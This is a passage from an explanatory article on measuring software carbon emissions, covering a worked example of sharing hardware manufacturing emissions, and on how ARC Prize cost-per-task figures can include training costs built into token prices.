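E is the electricity used, I is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, and M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware. R is a unit chosen to suit the software, such as a user or a request. The formula calculates M from how long the software reserves the machine, as a fraction of the machine's expected life, and how much of the machine it reserves. If making a server emitted 1,000 kilograms of carbon and the server should last four years, a program that reserves half of it for an hour is assigned about 14 grams of those emissions.

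This is equal sharing with a forecast, but an easier forecast than the one for training. Engineers know roughly how long servers last, and an owner can't make one last a thousand times longer by running more copies of a program. The specification for AI avoids a similar forecast for training by keeping one score for providers, who build models, and another for consumers, who use them. Training counts toward the provider's score, so the consumer's score is close to a marginal cost.

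### Cost per task in benchmarks

ARC Prize reports how much a developer would charge to run a model on its puzzles. Dividing that charge by the number of puzzles gives a cost per task, which shows whether a high score came from a very expensive search. A model that learned to solve similar puzzles in training can have a low cost per task, no matter how much the training cost.

The price may already include some of the cost of training compute, though. A company that wants to recover its training costs has to add an equal share of them to the price of each token, based on how many tokens it expects to sell. That forecast is private, and buyers can't separate the share from the running cost or the profit. A company that hosts someone else's freely downloadable model has no training costs to recover. Two models with the same training and running compute can therefore have different costs per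 task.
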